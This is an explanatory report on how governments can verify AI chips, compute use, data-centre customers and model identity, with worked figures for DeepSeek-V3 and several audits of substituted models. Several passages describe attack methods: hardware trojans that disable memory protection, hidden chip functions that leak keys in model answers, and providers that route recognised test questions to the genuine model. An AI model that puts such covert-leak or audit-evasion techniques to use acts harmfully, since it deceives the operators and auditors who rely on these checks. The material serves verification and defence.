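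These are good results for a small academic team, but the test covered only part of the problem. The team examined only the lowest layer, so it would have missed a trojan that changed only the wiring above. The red team also placed its changes at random, whereas a real attacker would choose the changes that are hardest to see.

Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, analysed the same images with a better algorithm, which compares the exact positions of the contacts in each cell, and found all 40 changes. False alarms fell on every chip except the 65 nm one. But they also found pairs of cells that look the same in the images but do different things, including five pairs at 28 nm. Most of these pairs are logical opposites. In a processor design that they simulated but did not manufacture, swapping a few cells for their lookalikes was enough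 to disable the checks that keep ordinary programs out of protected memory.

More expensive imaging might distinguish some of these cells. Designers can also avoid using pairs of cells that look alike, which the researchers expect to have little effect on size or speed. But designers cannot remove every opportunity to insert a trojan. In *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs*, 23 designers in four teams tried to protect 7 nm layouts before manufacture while three experts tried to insert trojans. Even the highly optimised layouts still had some weaknesses that the attackers could exploit.

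### From 28 nanometres to an AI chip

The H100 is made with a 5 nm-class process, several generations after 28 nm. These names no longer correspond to any single measurement on the chip, but the H100's features are roughly two to three times smaller in each direction than those of a 28 nm chip. The blue team took 36 hours to image just under 1 square millimetre of its 28 nm chip, and the H100's silicon covers 814 square millimetres. At the same rate and resolution, one microscope would need about three and a half years to image a single layer. Showing the smaller features equally clearly would require four to nine times as many image points, so the same layer would take between 14 and 31 years.

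An agency could use faster microscopes, or many at once, but it would still have to check the alarms. The 28 nm test produced one false alarm for about every 4,100 cells. At that rate, testing a chip with a billion cells would produce about 245,000, and checking each for one minute would take more than two working years. A better algorithm would reduce this number, but *Overcoming Data Scarcity and Confidentiality in Hardware Assurance via Synthetic Generation* (2026) notes that software still has trouble separating the parts of a chip accurately in noisy images of complex structures.

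Karadağ, Klix and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 187 papers on reconstructing circuits from chips and found that academic work is falling further behind modern chip generations. They could reproduce the main results of only seven of the 30 papers or projects that had published their tools or data. The equipment costs millions of dollars, and a national laboratory entering this field would have to develop much of the method itself.

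X-ray imaging can leave the chip intact, but the sharpest images have mostly required a synchrotron, a particle accelerator that produces very intense X-rays. *LamNI* describes an instrument that imaged part of a 16 nm chip in three dimensions with a resolution of about 19 nanometres. The imaged block was about 0.05 millimetres wide, and an H100 would need more than 330,000 such blocks. According to *A tabletop X-ray tomography instrument for nanometer-scale imaging*, the number of X-ray photons needed rises with the fourth power of the resolution, so doubling the detail takes 16 times as many. *3D atomic-scale metrology of strain relaxation and roughness in Gate-All-Around transistors* reports imaging prototypes of the newest transistors in nearly atomic detail, but it covers individual devices, not whole chips.

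Sampling helps if someone altered the layout file before production, because every chip then has the change and the agency needs to take only one apart. If someone altered a single batch, the agency will find the change only if it happens to pick a chip from that batch, and it cannot use any chip it has taken apart.

These methods would not have settled the H20 dispute, even with perfect images. Both studies of the 28 to 90 nm chips assume that the design is honest and that someone changed it later. The Chinese regulator suspected the designer, whose layout file would include any function it had hidden. To find such a function, an analyst would have to reconstruct the whole circuit and work out what every part was for, without a trustworthy design to compare it with.

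### Containment

Even if an agency cannot prove that hardware has no hidden function, it can limit what such a function could do. A Chinese data centre could have blocked a remote shutdown command by keeping its H20s on a well-isolated network, without knowing whether Nvidia or the regulator was right. Britain also relied on containment, and the Oversight Board noted that the design of most operators' networks limited attackers' access to vulnerable Huawei equipment.

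Isolating hardware can be simple. The Yutong bus had only one connection between its critical systems and the outside world, which Ruter could easily cut. Ruter also began to delay incoming signals to inspect updates before they reached the bus, and it is developing firewalls and stricter rules for future purchases. It wants these in place before the next generation of buses arrives, because their systems will be more closely connected and harder to isolate.

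A ministry can isolate an AI cluster by giving the servers no direct route to the internet and putting their management controllers on a separate network. Users send requests through a gateway that passes only requests and results. This blocks direct commands from outside, but a hidden function could still be triggered by a user's request or by a timer inside the chip. Secrets could also leave inside the answers. If a hidden function could encode just one bit in each answer, it could leak a 256-bit encryption key in 256 answers.

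Isolation also makes other checks harder. A completely disconnected chip cannot answer a landmark server, and the operator has to check its attestation offline. One solution is a relay that lets through only the random number and the signed reply, in a fixed format and at set times.

The agency downloads updates on a separate computer, checks their signatures and installs them on one test server. If that server behaves normally for, say, two weeks, the others get the same version. The supplier then cannot add a shut-off function to the whole cluster overnight, though a function that stays dormant during the trial could still get through. The delay also leaves known security flaws open for longer, so the agency needs a faster procedure for urgent repairs.

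A second supplier protects against a shutdown that isolation and update control fail to prevent. If a ministry runs 60% of its work on Nvidia chips and 40% on AMD chips, a hidden function that shuts down one make still leaves it with at least 40% of its capacity. The ministry can also run important calculations on both and compare the results, allowing for small rounding differences. The protection is incomplete because both companies use TSMC's factories and buy memory from the same few makers. The ministry must also maintain two sets of software and train staff on both, so it may decide to pay for a second supplier only for services that must keep running.

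## How much computing was done, by whom and for what?

An agency can use arithmetic to partly check a developer's claim about the size of a training run. Training a model means adjusting its parameters, the learned numbers that determine its output, while it processes a large amount of data. Developers measure the computing this takes in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. An agency can estimate the total from the size of the model or from the hardware. If the two estimates differ widely, at least one of the declared figures is wrong.

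### Two estimates of training compute

The first estimate needs the number of parameters *N* and the number of tokens *D*, the short pieces of text that the model processes. For each token, the model multiplies each parameter by another number and adds the result to a running total, which takes two operations. Training then works backwards through the model to find out how to change each parameter, which takes about four more. The total is therefore

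*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

The second estimate needs the number of chips, the time they ran, their peak speed and their utilisation, which is the share of the peak speed that they actually reached:

*C* = chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and other chips. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta reported 38% to 43% for a 2024 model that it trained on up to 16,000 H100s. An agency that knows nothing else about a large run could reasonably assume 30% to 45%.

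DeepSeek-V3 is an older model, released in December 2024, but its Chinese developer, DeepSeek, disclosed enough about it for readers to apply both formulas. The model has 671 billion parameters and uses only 37 billion of them for each token. According to DeepSeek's technical report, pre-training, the main stage of training, covered 14.8 trillion tokens and took about 2.66 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s. The H800 was a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, with slower connections between chips but the same 16-bit speed of about 989 trillion operations per second.

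The first formula gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3×10^24 FLOP. The chips could have done about 9.5×10^24 FLOP in 2.66 million chip-hours at full 16-bit speed. The declared run therefore needed about 35% of their peak, which is plausible.

The factor of 6 leaves out the computation needed to compare each token with earlier ones. Including it adds roughly 14% to the computing total for DeepSeek-V3's design and raises the utilisation to about 39%, the same figure DeepSeek later published in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*. Most of the multiplications in training used 8-bit numbers, for which the chip's peak is twice as high, so training reached only about 20% of that peak.

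The comparison can expose mistakes as well as lies. An official who used all 671 billion parameters would calculate 6×10^25 FLOP, which would imply that the chips ran at more than six times their maximum 16-bit speed. If DeepSeek had claimed to need only 400,000 chip-hours, the chips would have had to exceed even their maximum 8-bit speed.

### What a consistent declaration can hide

A developer can keep the two estimates consistent by understating both. If DeepSeek had used twice as many tokens and chip-hours as it declared, the calculated utilisation would have been the same. An agency can count the parameters of a published model, but it cannot read the number of training tokens from the file. It needs evidence from outside the declaration, such as electricity bills or a cloud provider's usage records.

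Even an accurate declaration covers only the run it describes. DeepSeek estimated that training V3 cost about $5.6 million, assuming a rent of $2 per chip-hour, but its report excluded earlier research and experiments. That earlier work can cost far more than the final run, because developers try many designs and discard most. When a developer trains a model on another model's answers, a practice called distillation, such an estimate also omits the computing used to produce those answers.

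The declared hours are also a poor guide to how many chips a developer owns. DeepSeek used a cluster of 2,048 H800s, which would need about 54 days for the pre-training. In January 2025 SemiAnalysis estimated that the company had access to about 50,000 chips of the same generation. If so, the cluster was about 4% of the total, and the rest could have done more than 20 undisclosed runs of the same size in the same 54 days. Even if the declared run was genuine, it would not show whether the other chips had entered China legally.

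Governments have begun to attach legal duties to these estimates. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission within two weeks and has additional duties to assess and reduce risks. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 accept both estimation methods and allow an error of up to 30%.

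DeepSeek-V3's pre-training used 3.3×10^24 FLOP, about a third of the threshold. A 30% error in that figure would not put the model over the threshold, and neither would adding the later stages of training, which used less than 5% as many chip-hours. But the Act also counts other computing used to improve the model before release, including generating synthetic training data. DeepSeek used answers from one of its other models in V3's final training stage, so a regulator would need to know how much computing produced them.

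At DeepSeek's efficiency, a run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 8.1 million H800-hours. A cluster of 2,048 chips would take five and a half months, while 50,000 chips could finish in a week. To notice such a run while it is happening, an agency therefore has to know which sites have tens of thousands of chips.

### Estimating a data centre's capacity from outside

Electricity supply limits how many chips a site can run. To estimate this limit, an analyst first divides the site's total power by 1.3 to remove cooling and electrical losses. That figure is the ratio of total power to the power used by computing equipment, and it is a reasonable assumption for a warm country. The analyst then subtracts perhaps 10% for storage and network equipment, and divides the rest by the power each chip needs, including its share of the power used by the rest of the server.

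For a site that draws 100 megawatts, the computing equipment gets about 77 megawatts and the AI servers about 69. An eight-chip H100 server needs about 10 kilowatts, or 1.25 per chip, so the site can run about 55,000 H100s. Newer chips need more power each but do more work with it:

| 100-megawatt site | H100s in eight-chip servers | Blackwell chips in 72-chip racks |
|---|---|---|
| Power per chip, with its share of the server | 1.25 kW | about 1.8 kW |
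| Number of chips | about 55,000 | about 38,000 |
| H100-equivalents, by TPP | about 55,000 | about 87,000 |
| DeepSeek-V3-sized runs in 30 days | about 15 | about 24 |

Changing the cooling ratio to 1.1 or 1.5 changes the estimate only to about 65,000 or 48,000 H100s. The type of chip is a bigger source of error, and the biggest is whether the site uses all the power it could. A new data centre may have a 100-megawatt connection and two empty halls, and ordinary servers use power too. At the rate in the table, the half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts that reportedly serves the Chinese market could run nearly 400,000 H100s, but the real number is probably much lower because many halls contain no AI chips.

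A host state can check an operator's declared chip count against the site's electricity meter. Each H100 adds about 1.8 kilowatts to the reading, including cooling and other equipment. Suppose an operator declares 20,000 H100s but the site draws 80 megawatts on average. The declared chips would account for only about 36 megawatts, and the remaining 44 could supply another 24,000 chips. If the site draws only 10 megawatts, many of the declared chips are idle, in storage or somewhere else, and the agency has a good reason to send an inspector.

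Nearly all this electricity turns into heat, so the cooling equipment provides a separate check. A system that cools by evaporation loses about 1.5 litres of water for every kilowatt-hour of heat, or about 2.8 million litres a day for 77 megawatts of computing equipment. The water company's records should show this use, though it will be much lower if the site uses a closed cooling circuit.

Analysts without access to bills can look at satellite images. Epoch AI uses images and building permits for its database of large AI data centres, and estimates cooling capacity from the number and size of the fans on the roofs or beside the buildings. The images can also show substations, backup generators and construction progress, but not whether a hall contains Nvidia servers or a bank's computers. Rooftop equipment may also be larger than the site needs.

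Thermal images can show whether equipment is running. In 2025, the mayor of Memphis, Tennessee, said that only 15 of the 35 gas turbines at a data centre run by the AI company xAI were on. The Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy group, published aerial thermal images showing heat from 33 of them. Utility records can miss power generated on site, so a data centre with its own turbines can use far more than its grid meter shows.

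Network equipment gives a clue to what the chips are for. Thousands of chips training one model have to exchange results constantly, so each needs a fast connection to all the others. In a common two-layer layout, 96 switches with 64 ports each connect 2,048 chips at full speed. Connecting 65,536 chips takes a third layer and 5,120 switches. A customs office that finds 96 of these switches in an operator's import papers, but only 500 AI chips, should ask what the other ports are for. The operator may be planning to expand. A site that only answers users' questions can use a simpler network, though many operators buy the faster kind so that they can also train models.

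### Hard drives to Malaysia

Even a perfect count of the chips does not show who is using them. In June 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that four Chinese engineers had flown from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur in early March, each with a suitcase containing 15 hard drives of AI training data. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre, where the engineers planned to train a model and take it home.

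The employer had first rented through a subsidiary in Singapore. When checks became stricter, it registered a company in Malaysia with three Malaysian directors and an offshore parent. A provider that looked only at its customer's registration and directors would have seen a local company.

If each server had eight chips, the company had access to about 2,400, enough to complete a training run the size of DeepSeek-V3's in about 46 days. None of the chips had to leave the data centre, so neither a serial-number inspection nor a landmark server would have detected anything wrong. The training data arrived by plane, so monitoring the internet connection would not have revealed it either.

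Malaysia's trade ministry, MITI, said it was checking with other agencies whether anyone had broken Malaysian law. The export permit Malaysia introduced the following month would not have applied, because the chips stayed in Malaysia. Malaysia would need a rule about data-centre customers to control this kind of use.

US law was little help because it did not then stop data centres from renting computing power to Chinese customers. The November 2026 rule narrows this exception considerably but does not remove it, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

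### Who must check whom under the US rule

The new rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around restrictions on shipping chips, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The rule makes companies do the checking. The Bureau demands "robust due diligence" from data centres, foreign foundries and chip exporters. They must find out whether anyone in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo owns or controls part of a customer, even through other companies.

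The search for owners is wider than the licence requirement. That requirement applies only above 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s, and depends on where the customer's headquarters or ultimate parent is. A Chinese investor that owns 10% of a Singaporean customer would not normally be its ultimate parent, but the operator still has to find out about the investor.

An exporter needs a licence if it has "knowledge" that the chips will go to such a data centre. In US export law, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, and officials can infer it if, for example, the exporter deliberately avoids asking a data centre about its tenants.

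If a data centre starts serving such customers later, its owner or operator, or whoever else makes the transfer, must get the licence. Under the rule, data centres that were already serving them have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November 2026, to get one or "face future export restrictions". The Bureau reviews applications case by case, so it does not automatically refuse a licence because a customer is Chinese.

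The rule covers "direct or indirect" access, so it would apply to the engineers in Malaysia even though they worked inside the building. Their 300 servers would have had about three times the threshold amount of computing power. The rule also requires an operator to look beyond its immediate customer. If a data centre in Johor rents 1,000 H100s to a Singaporean cloud company, which rents 800 of them to a company in Shanghai, the Shanghai company has access to about 12.7 million TPP. The Johor operator may then need a licence, even though it has never dealt with a Chinese customer.

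Chips split between buildings may still count together toward the threshold. Morrison Foerster explains that the rule adds together "linked data centers", which are networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A customer could instead rent 700 H100s from each of five unrelated providers. Each provider might be below the limit, and none would normally see the others' contracts. Training one model across all five would be slower, but the customer could easily run separate experiments at each.

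The threshold limits how much computing power a customer has at one time, not how much it uses in total. A company with 750 H100s is just below the threshold and could repeat DeepSeek-V3's pre-training in about five months. A run of 10^26 FLOP, closer to the scale of recent leading models, would take the same company more than 12 years. The rule therefore makes it much harder to train a leading model at one site, but does little to prevent training a smaller model or improving an existing one.

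Commercial recommender systems, which choose products for online shoppers or posts for social media users, are exempt, but this exemption is hard to verify. A Chinese online retailer with 5,000 chips in Johor could use them to recommend shoes during the day and train a language model at night. Even with the customer's correct name and parent company, the operator would still need to know what the chips were doing.

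### How cloud providers identify customers

Cloud providers can copy most of their customer checks from banks. A provider collects registration papers, confirms the identity of the people who sign the contract, and screens the company and its owners much as a seller does before shipping hardware. It can then check whether the customer's behaviour contradicts what the customer has said about itself. For example, a provider should ask more questions if a start-up claims to be Malaysian but its staff always log in from Hangzhou and a company in Hong Kong pays its bills.

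US licence conditions for chip exports to China already require applicants to list remote users who are located in, or have their ultimate parent in, Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela (Federal Register, 2026). In January 2024 the Commerce Department also proposed requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of all foreign customers and report those who train large models that could be used for cyberattacks.

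A company's address can mislead people about who controls it. *Two Californian Nvidia AI chip customers are really Chinese-owned* (Haslam, 2026) describes two companies in California that buy Nvidia's advanced chips and have links to Chinese parents. One changed its name after the United States blacklisted its parent, and the other was one of Nvidia's "preferred partners". Checking the new name against a sanctions list would have produced no match, so a provider also needs the company's former names and its owners' names.

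Resellers make identification harder still, because a provider can easily have a paying customer without knowing the actual user. In August 2024, Reuters reported on tender documents in which Chinese universities and research institutes sought access to advanced American chips through the cloud, which was legal. Shenzhen University had spent 200,000 yuan (about $28,000) on an Amazon cloud account, bought through a Chinese intermediary, that gave it access to servers with A100s and H100s. At $2 per chip-hour, this would pay for about 20 chips for a month, far below the threshold in the 2026 rule.

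Providers also have a conflict of interest, because the customers they check are the ones who pay them. A provider with unused capacity has a reason to accept a weak explanation from a customer, and a more careful competitor may lose that customer to it. A host state can reduce this problem by applying the same identification rule to every provider and auditing a random sample of customer files. The auditor should telephone some of the customers, visit their offices and compare their number of staff with the amount of computing they rent.

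A provider knows how many chip-hours to bill a customer for, even if it knows nothing about the customer's work. That number caps the amount of training the customer could have done there. An H100 would take about 2.8 million hours to perform 10^25 FLOP at full 16-bit speed, or about 1.4 million at full 8-bit speed. A customer who rented fewer than 1.4 million H100-hours therefore could not have completed a run of that size on that provider's chips at either precision. Adding up a customer's hours across providers gives a better limit, but the agency can do that only if the providers report the customer's ultimate parent in the same form.

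### Checking the workload

To learn what the chips are doing, an agency has to measure the work itself. Most proposals for this come from researchers studying international AI treaties, who assume that states will cheat if they can. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six largely independent approaches. One uses security features inside the chips, two use separate devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for instance through whistleblower programmes. It concludes that the combination could eventually work, but many of the technologies have yet to be built or tested against determined cheating.

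A network tap is a device on the cable between servers that copies some of the traffic. Training spread across many servers produces large, regular exchanges as the chips combine their results, while a model answering users produces smaller, less regular ones. The tap cannot store everything, because an H100 server with eight 400-gigabit-per-second connections can send about 35 petabytes a day. It would instead keep hashes, or complete recordings of a few randomly chosen moments.

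The tap does not capture traffic between chips inside a server. This mattered less when a server held eight chips, but a modern rack connects 72 chips internally, and a customer could fine-tune a large model there without sending much over the monitored cables. The agency also has to make sure that no other cable bypasses the tap.

Power sensors are simpler and reveal less about the data. A busy H100 draws up to 700 watts and an idle one perhaps a tenth of that, so sensor readings can quickly disprove a claim that a group of chips was switched on but unused. Large training runs also produce a recognisable pattern of power use, because all the chips calculate and then wait at the same time. Meta reported that its data centre's power use could change instantly by tens of megawatts while it trained Llama 3.

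An operator who knows about the sensor can disguise this rhythm by running meaningless calculations while the chips wait. Sensor readings are therefore better evidence of how hard the chips worked than of what they worked on. The exemption for recommender systems would be especially hard to check with sensors, because some newer recommenders use the same type of neural network as language models and probably have similar power patterns.

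The most informative check is to repeat some of the work. *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes one version. During training, the developer regularly saves the model's weights and records which data it used between saves. The developer gives the agency a hash of each record, which reveals nothing about the contents but prevents the developer from changing them later without being detected. The agency then picks a few intervals at random. For each one, it starts from the saved weights, runs the declared program on the declared data using chips it trusts, and checks whether the result matches the next set of saved weights.

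If 5% of the intervals are false, the agency needs to check 59 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the same number as for missing servers. DeepSeek-V3's pre-training would consist of about 5,200 intervals of 15 minutes. Repeating 59 of them would take about 1% of the original computing, or about five days on 256 trusted chips.

Even if the developer is honest, two runs of the same training program will rarely give exactly the same results. Computers round decimal numbers, and adding them in a different order can change the last digits. These differences slowly grow as the program runs. The agency can require software that always adds in the same order, which makes training somewhat slower, or it can accept results that differ by less than a set tolerance. The tolerance has to be wide enough to allow for rounding errors but too narrow for a developer to hide other changes.

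Repeating the declared work also cannot reveal work the developer left out of its records. Suppose a customer declares a run that occupies 1,500 of its 2,000 chips and says the others are idle. All 59 intervals may be genuine while the other 500 chips train a secret model. The methods work better together because power sensors would show that the 500 chips were busy, and hashes from the network taps would tie the declared run to the chips that performed it.

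| Check | What it can show | Readiness | What the customer has to reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing records | Upper limit on computing | Usable now | Amount and dates of use |
| Power sensors | Whether chips were busy, and some patterns of work | Sensors are available, but recognising disguised work is unproven | Timing and intensity of use |
| Network taps | Whether servers worked together | Parts are available, but a secure system needs development | Traffic patterns, and some content if the tap records it |
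| Repeating sampled work | Whether the declared training took place | Shown in research on small models, but not established for large clusters | Weights, code and data, at least to the trusted chips |

### Keeping the customer's work secret

The checks that reveal the most about a workload also require access to the most valuable secrets. A model's weights fit on a few hard drives, and anyone who copies them can use the model without paying to train it. A developer that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on training will not give the weights to a foreign agency just because the agency promises that its staff are honest. The data may also include medical records or other personal information that the developer is not allowed to share.

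One solution is to put the trusted chips in a sealed room at the data centre, with no connection to the outside. The developer loads the sampled records, the chips repeat the work, and only a short result stating which intervals matched leaves the room. Both sides can inspect the equipment beforehand and watch the door. Afterwards, they erase or destroy the storage.

Both sides then have to trust the same chips. The developer worries that a hidden function could leak the weights, and the agency worries that it could report a false match. Neither can rule this out by testing, but they can choose chips at random from an ordinary shipment, so that a saboteur would not know which ones to alter. Keeping the result very short also limits how much a hidden function could leak.

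Network taps and power sensors need similar precautions. A tap that stores complete traffic could collect parts of the model, and very fast power measurements can sometimes reveal the numbers a chip is processing. An agency that only wants to know whether a chip is busy can record its average power once per second and discard the rest.

Scher and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that greater access, such as physical inspections of data centres, can often replace technical methods that are not ready. An inspector who is allowed to read the job records, question the engineers and look at the code can learn a lot without any new device.

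Such access is easier to get when a ministry pays for the training run, because it can write the access into the contract. A host state can also require it from commercial tenants, but those with valuable models may move to a country that requires less. They are much more likely to accept power readings and a list of chip-hours, which an agency can collect from every large customer. The agency could then ask for closer access only where the records conflict, for example when a tenant that claims to run an online shop uses its chips at full power around the clock for two months.

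## Is the AI model the one declared, and what was it built from?

A ministry can know which chips an AI system runs on and still not know which model it has bought. In March 2026 the American company Anysphere released Composer 2, the main model in its coding tool Cursor, as its own product. Anysphere had built it on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), this became public only after an independent developer identified the underlying model from an internal model name in the service's traffic, which included "kimi", the name of Moonshot's models.

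Buyers may have to check three claims about a model. Integrity means that the files are the ones the developer released. Identity means that an online service runs the model it names. Lineage concerns which other models, if any, the developer started from. A customer could have confirmed that Cursor was running Composer 2 without knowing that it was built from a Chinese model.

The Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China warn in a 2026 report that a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models for customer support, and DoorDash has deployed 25 Chinese model families, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Neither company had paid a Chinese developer, so an auditor would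 have found no sign of the models in their invoices. A ministry that rents an assistant from such a company could be using Qwen even if the contract doesn't mention it.

The chairmen want Americans to use fewer Chinese models, and Global Times' *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash on use of Chinese AI* (2026) quotes Chinese experts who call the inquiry politically driven. Even a buyer with no objection to Chinese models needs to know what its model was built from, because the original developer's licence may restrict how the buyer can use it, and security flaws in the original may affect every model built from it.

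### Hashes, signatures and bills of materials

A buyer receives an open-weight model as a set of files. The largest contain the weights, and smaller ones contain settings and software. A model with 70 billion parameters at 16 bits each takes up about 140 gigabytes. An engineer can check the files' integrity in minutes by computing a hash of each one and comparing it with the developer's.

Hugging Face, the main public repository for such models, displays a hash for each large file. But an intruder who replaces a file there also changes the displayed hash, so the agency should get the correct hashes from the developer through a separate channel.

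Digital signatures make this easier. In 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, published a format for signing models that it had developed with companies including Google and Nvidia. The signing tool lists every file and its hash in a manifest and signs the manifest, so the verifier can detect missing or added files as well as changed ones. Developers can sign with their own long-term key or use Sigstore, a free service that checks that the signer controls a particular account, issues a certificate that lasts about ten minutes, and records the signature in a public log. Nvidia has signed the models in its catalogue since March 2025.

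A valid signature proves that whoever controls the key or account signed exactly these files, but not that the signer trained the model. Anyone can download Qwen, rename it and validly sign the result. A signature is also no evidence that the model is safe.

Many buyers run a quantised version of a model, which stores each weight in fewer bits so that the model fits on fewer chips. Quantising changes the weight files and therefore their hashes. The agency can repeat the conversion from the signed original, using the same tool and settings, and check whether it gets the same files. Otherwise it has to rely on whoever did the conversion to sign the new files and state the hash of the original. The agency should also insist on a file format that holds only numbers, such as safetensors, because files in some older formats can run hidden programs when opened.

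A bill of materials for AI is a structured list of a system's models, data and software that a program can search. The two main standards are SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, which added sections for AI models and datasets in 2024, and CycloneDX, from the software-security foundation OWASP, which has covered machine-learning models since 2023. Both can record a model's supplier, version, hashes, licence and training data, and the model it was built from. A complete list for Composer 2 would have named Moonshot's model. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the House chairmen recommend creating an AI bill of materials and a standard for recording where models come from.

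A bill of materials is only the supplier's declaration, and a supplier can hide a model's origin by leaving it off the list. The list is most useful when an honest supplier's product turns out to have a problem. If researchers find a flaw in one version of Qwen, a ministry with bills of materials for 200 systems can search them in minutes instead of writing to every supplier.

### Does the service run the model it names?

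A ministry that rents a model over the internet receives the model's answers but not its files, so it can't check the model by hashing the files. The provider may be tempted to substitute a smaller model, which costs less to run. The ministry can compare the service's answers with those of a reference copy, but it needs statistics to do so because a model usually answers the same question differently each time.

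Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed an early test of this kind. They took 25 prompts, collected an average of ten answers to each from both the service and a reference copy, and counted how often two answers to the same prompt had the same token in the same position. If *R* is the average number of matches between two reference answers, *S* between two of the service's answers, and *X* between one of each, the distance between the two sources is

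*D* = *R* + *S* − 2*X*

If the service runs the same model as the reference copy, the three averages should be about equal and *D* close to zero. Suppose two answers from the same source match in 12 of 50 positions on average, but two from different sources match in only 9. Then *D* is 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. To find out whether chance could explain this, the tester can randomly divide all the answers to each prompt into two groups and recalculate *D*, perhaps a thousand times. If fewer than 5% of these divisions give a *D* of 6 or more, the tester raises an alarm.

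At that false-alarm rate, the test detected quantised and watermarked versions of a model in a median of 77.4% of trials. The researchers then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, at a cost of less than a dollar per service, and flagged 11. This did not prove that any provider had swapped models, because quantisation or unusual settings can also trigger an alarm. A pass didn't rule out a swap either, because in simulations the test detected only 75% of swaps between the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. Such a swap would be a profitable fraud. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the providers whose services passed. The paper discloses this and states that Together saw no results before publication.

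A provider is harder to catch if it uses the cheaper model for only some requests. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes this trick and another, in which the provider recognises test questions and sends them to the genuine model. One defence is to make the test look like ordinary use. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) presents a method for doing this that needs only one answer per prompt from the service.

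Honest providers also differ in how random they make answers, whether they discourage repetition and whether they add their own instructions to every request. Testers have to allow for these differences to avoid accusing honest companies, but they may then miss real fraud. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) calibrated the 2024 and 2025 tests to tolerate such settings. With 200 requests and short answers, neither test then detected a provider that replaced 10% of its answers.

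Their own method uses the weights of the model that the provider claims to run. The tester's copy reads each answer from the service and calculates how surprising it finds every token. The surprise is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the copy gave to that token. The score for a whole answer is

*z* = Σ(*s* − *h*) / √Σ*v*

where *s* is the surprise of each token, *h* is the average surprise the copy expected at that point, and *v* is the expected variance. The method first adjusts the assumed level of randomness to suit the whole batch of answers, which removes much of the effect of honest settings. It then counts the answers with a *z* above 3. If a provider replaces 10% of 200 answers, about 20 come from another model. The test raises an alarm if more than 5 to 8 answers are that unusual, depending on the model and the type of request.

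The method wrongly flagged honest services in at most 6.9% of audits, across 26 services. An audit of 200 requests cost less than 16 cents in fees and took two to eight minutes on one GPU. How often it detected a substitution depended mainly on how similar the substitute was to the claimed model, in this example Qwen3.8-27B:

| Substitute | 5% of answers replaced | 10% replaced | 25% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
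| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another developer | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 69% | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous version, from an outside provider | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| The same previous version, from the developer's own platform | 0% | 0% | 7% |

These figures are for 200 requests with ordinary user settings. Doubling the number of requests did not help for the case in the last row. The researchers created the mixtures of genuine and substituted answers themselves, so the results don't show how the test would perform against a provider trying to evade it. One service that openly adds its own instructions to requests failed 79% of the audits with short answers and 99% of those with longer ones, so an agency should ask the provider what it adds before alleging fraud.

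This method doesn't work for closed models such as GPT or Claude, because outsiders don't have their weights. The tester can instead use the developer's own service as the reference, or a fingerprinting program that sends the model a fixed set of questions and finds the closest match to its answers in a database of known models. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) fingerprinted 24 models sold by three unofficial resellers and found that 11 did not match the advertised model. At two of the resellers, the answers from the model sold as GPT-5 were most similar to those of GLM-4-9B, a small Chinese open-weight model.

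In a controlled trial with known models, the fingerprinting program raised false alarms in 3% of cases and missed 5% of substitutions. If all 24 models had been genuine, the researchers would have expected about one false alarm, so 11 alarms are strong evidence that something was wrong. They are weaker evidence of which models the resellers used, because the program can name the wrong model if the real one is missing from its database. The substitutions also mattered to users. On a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84% correctly through the official service and about 37% through the resellers.

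A ministry can protect itself by taking prompts from its ordinary work and sending them from ordinary accounts over several weeks. It should also repeat the test, because a provider can switch models after passing.

### Can the answers reveal the type of chip?

Different chips add numbers in different orders and round them differently, so the same model can produce slightly different probabilities on two types of chip, and occasionally a different word. *Hardware and Software Platform Inference*, a 2024 paper, used these differences to identify the hardware a model was running on. With access to the model's internals, the method distinguished types of hardware with 84% to 100% accuracy. With only the outputs, it was at best three times as accurate as random guessing, which would be 30% if there were ten possible chips.

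Rounding also depends on the software, the quantisation and how many requests the chip processes together, all of which the operator can change. An agency that suspects a Chinese service of running on Nvidia chips instead of Huawei's might get a useful hint from the service's answers. The agency could not use this method to tell one H100 from another, or to show that someone had smuggled the chips.

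### Comparing the weights of two models

When developers train a model from scratch, they first fill it with random numbers. When they fine-tune an existing model, they start from its finished weights, and traces of the original random numbers remain. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents tests for these traces.

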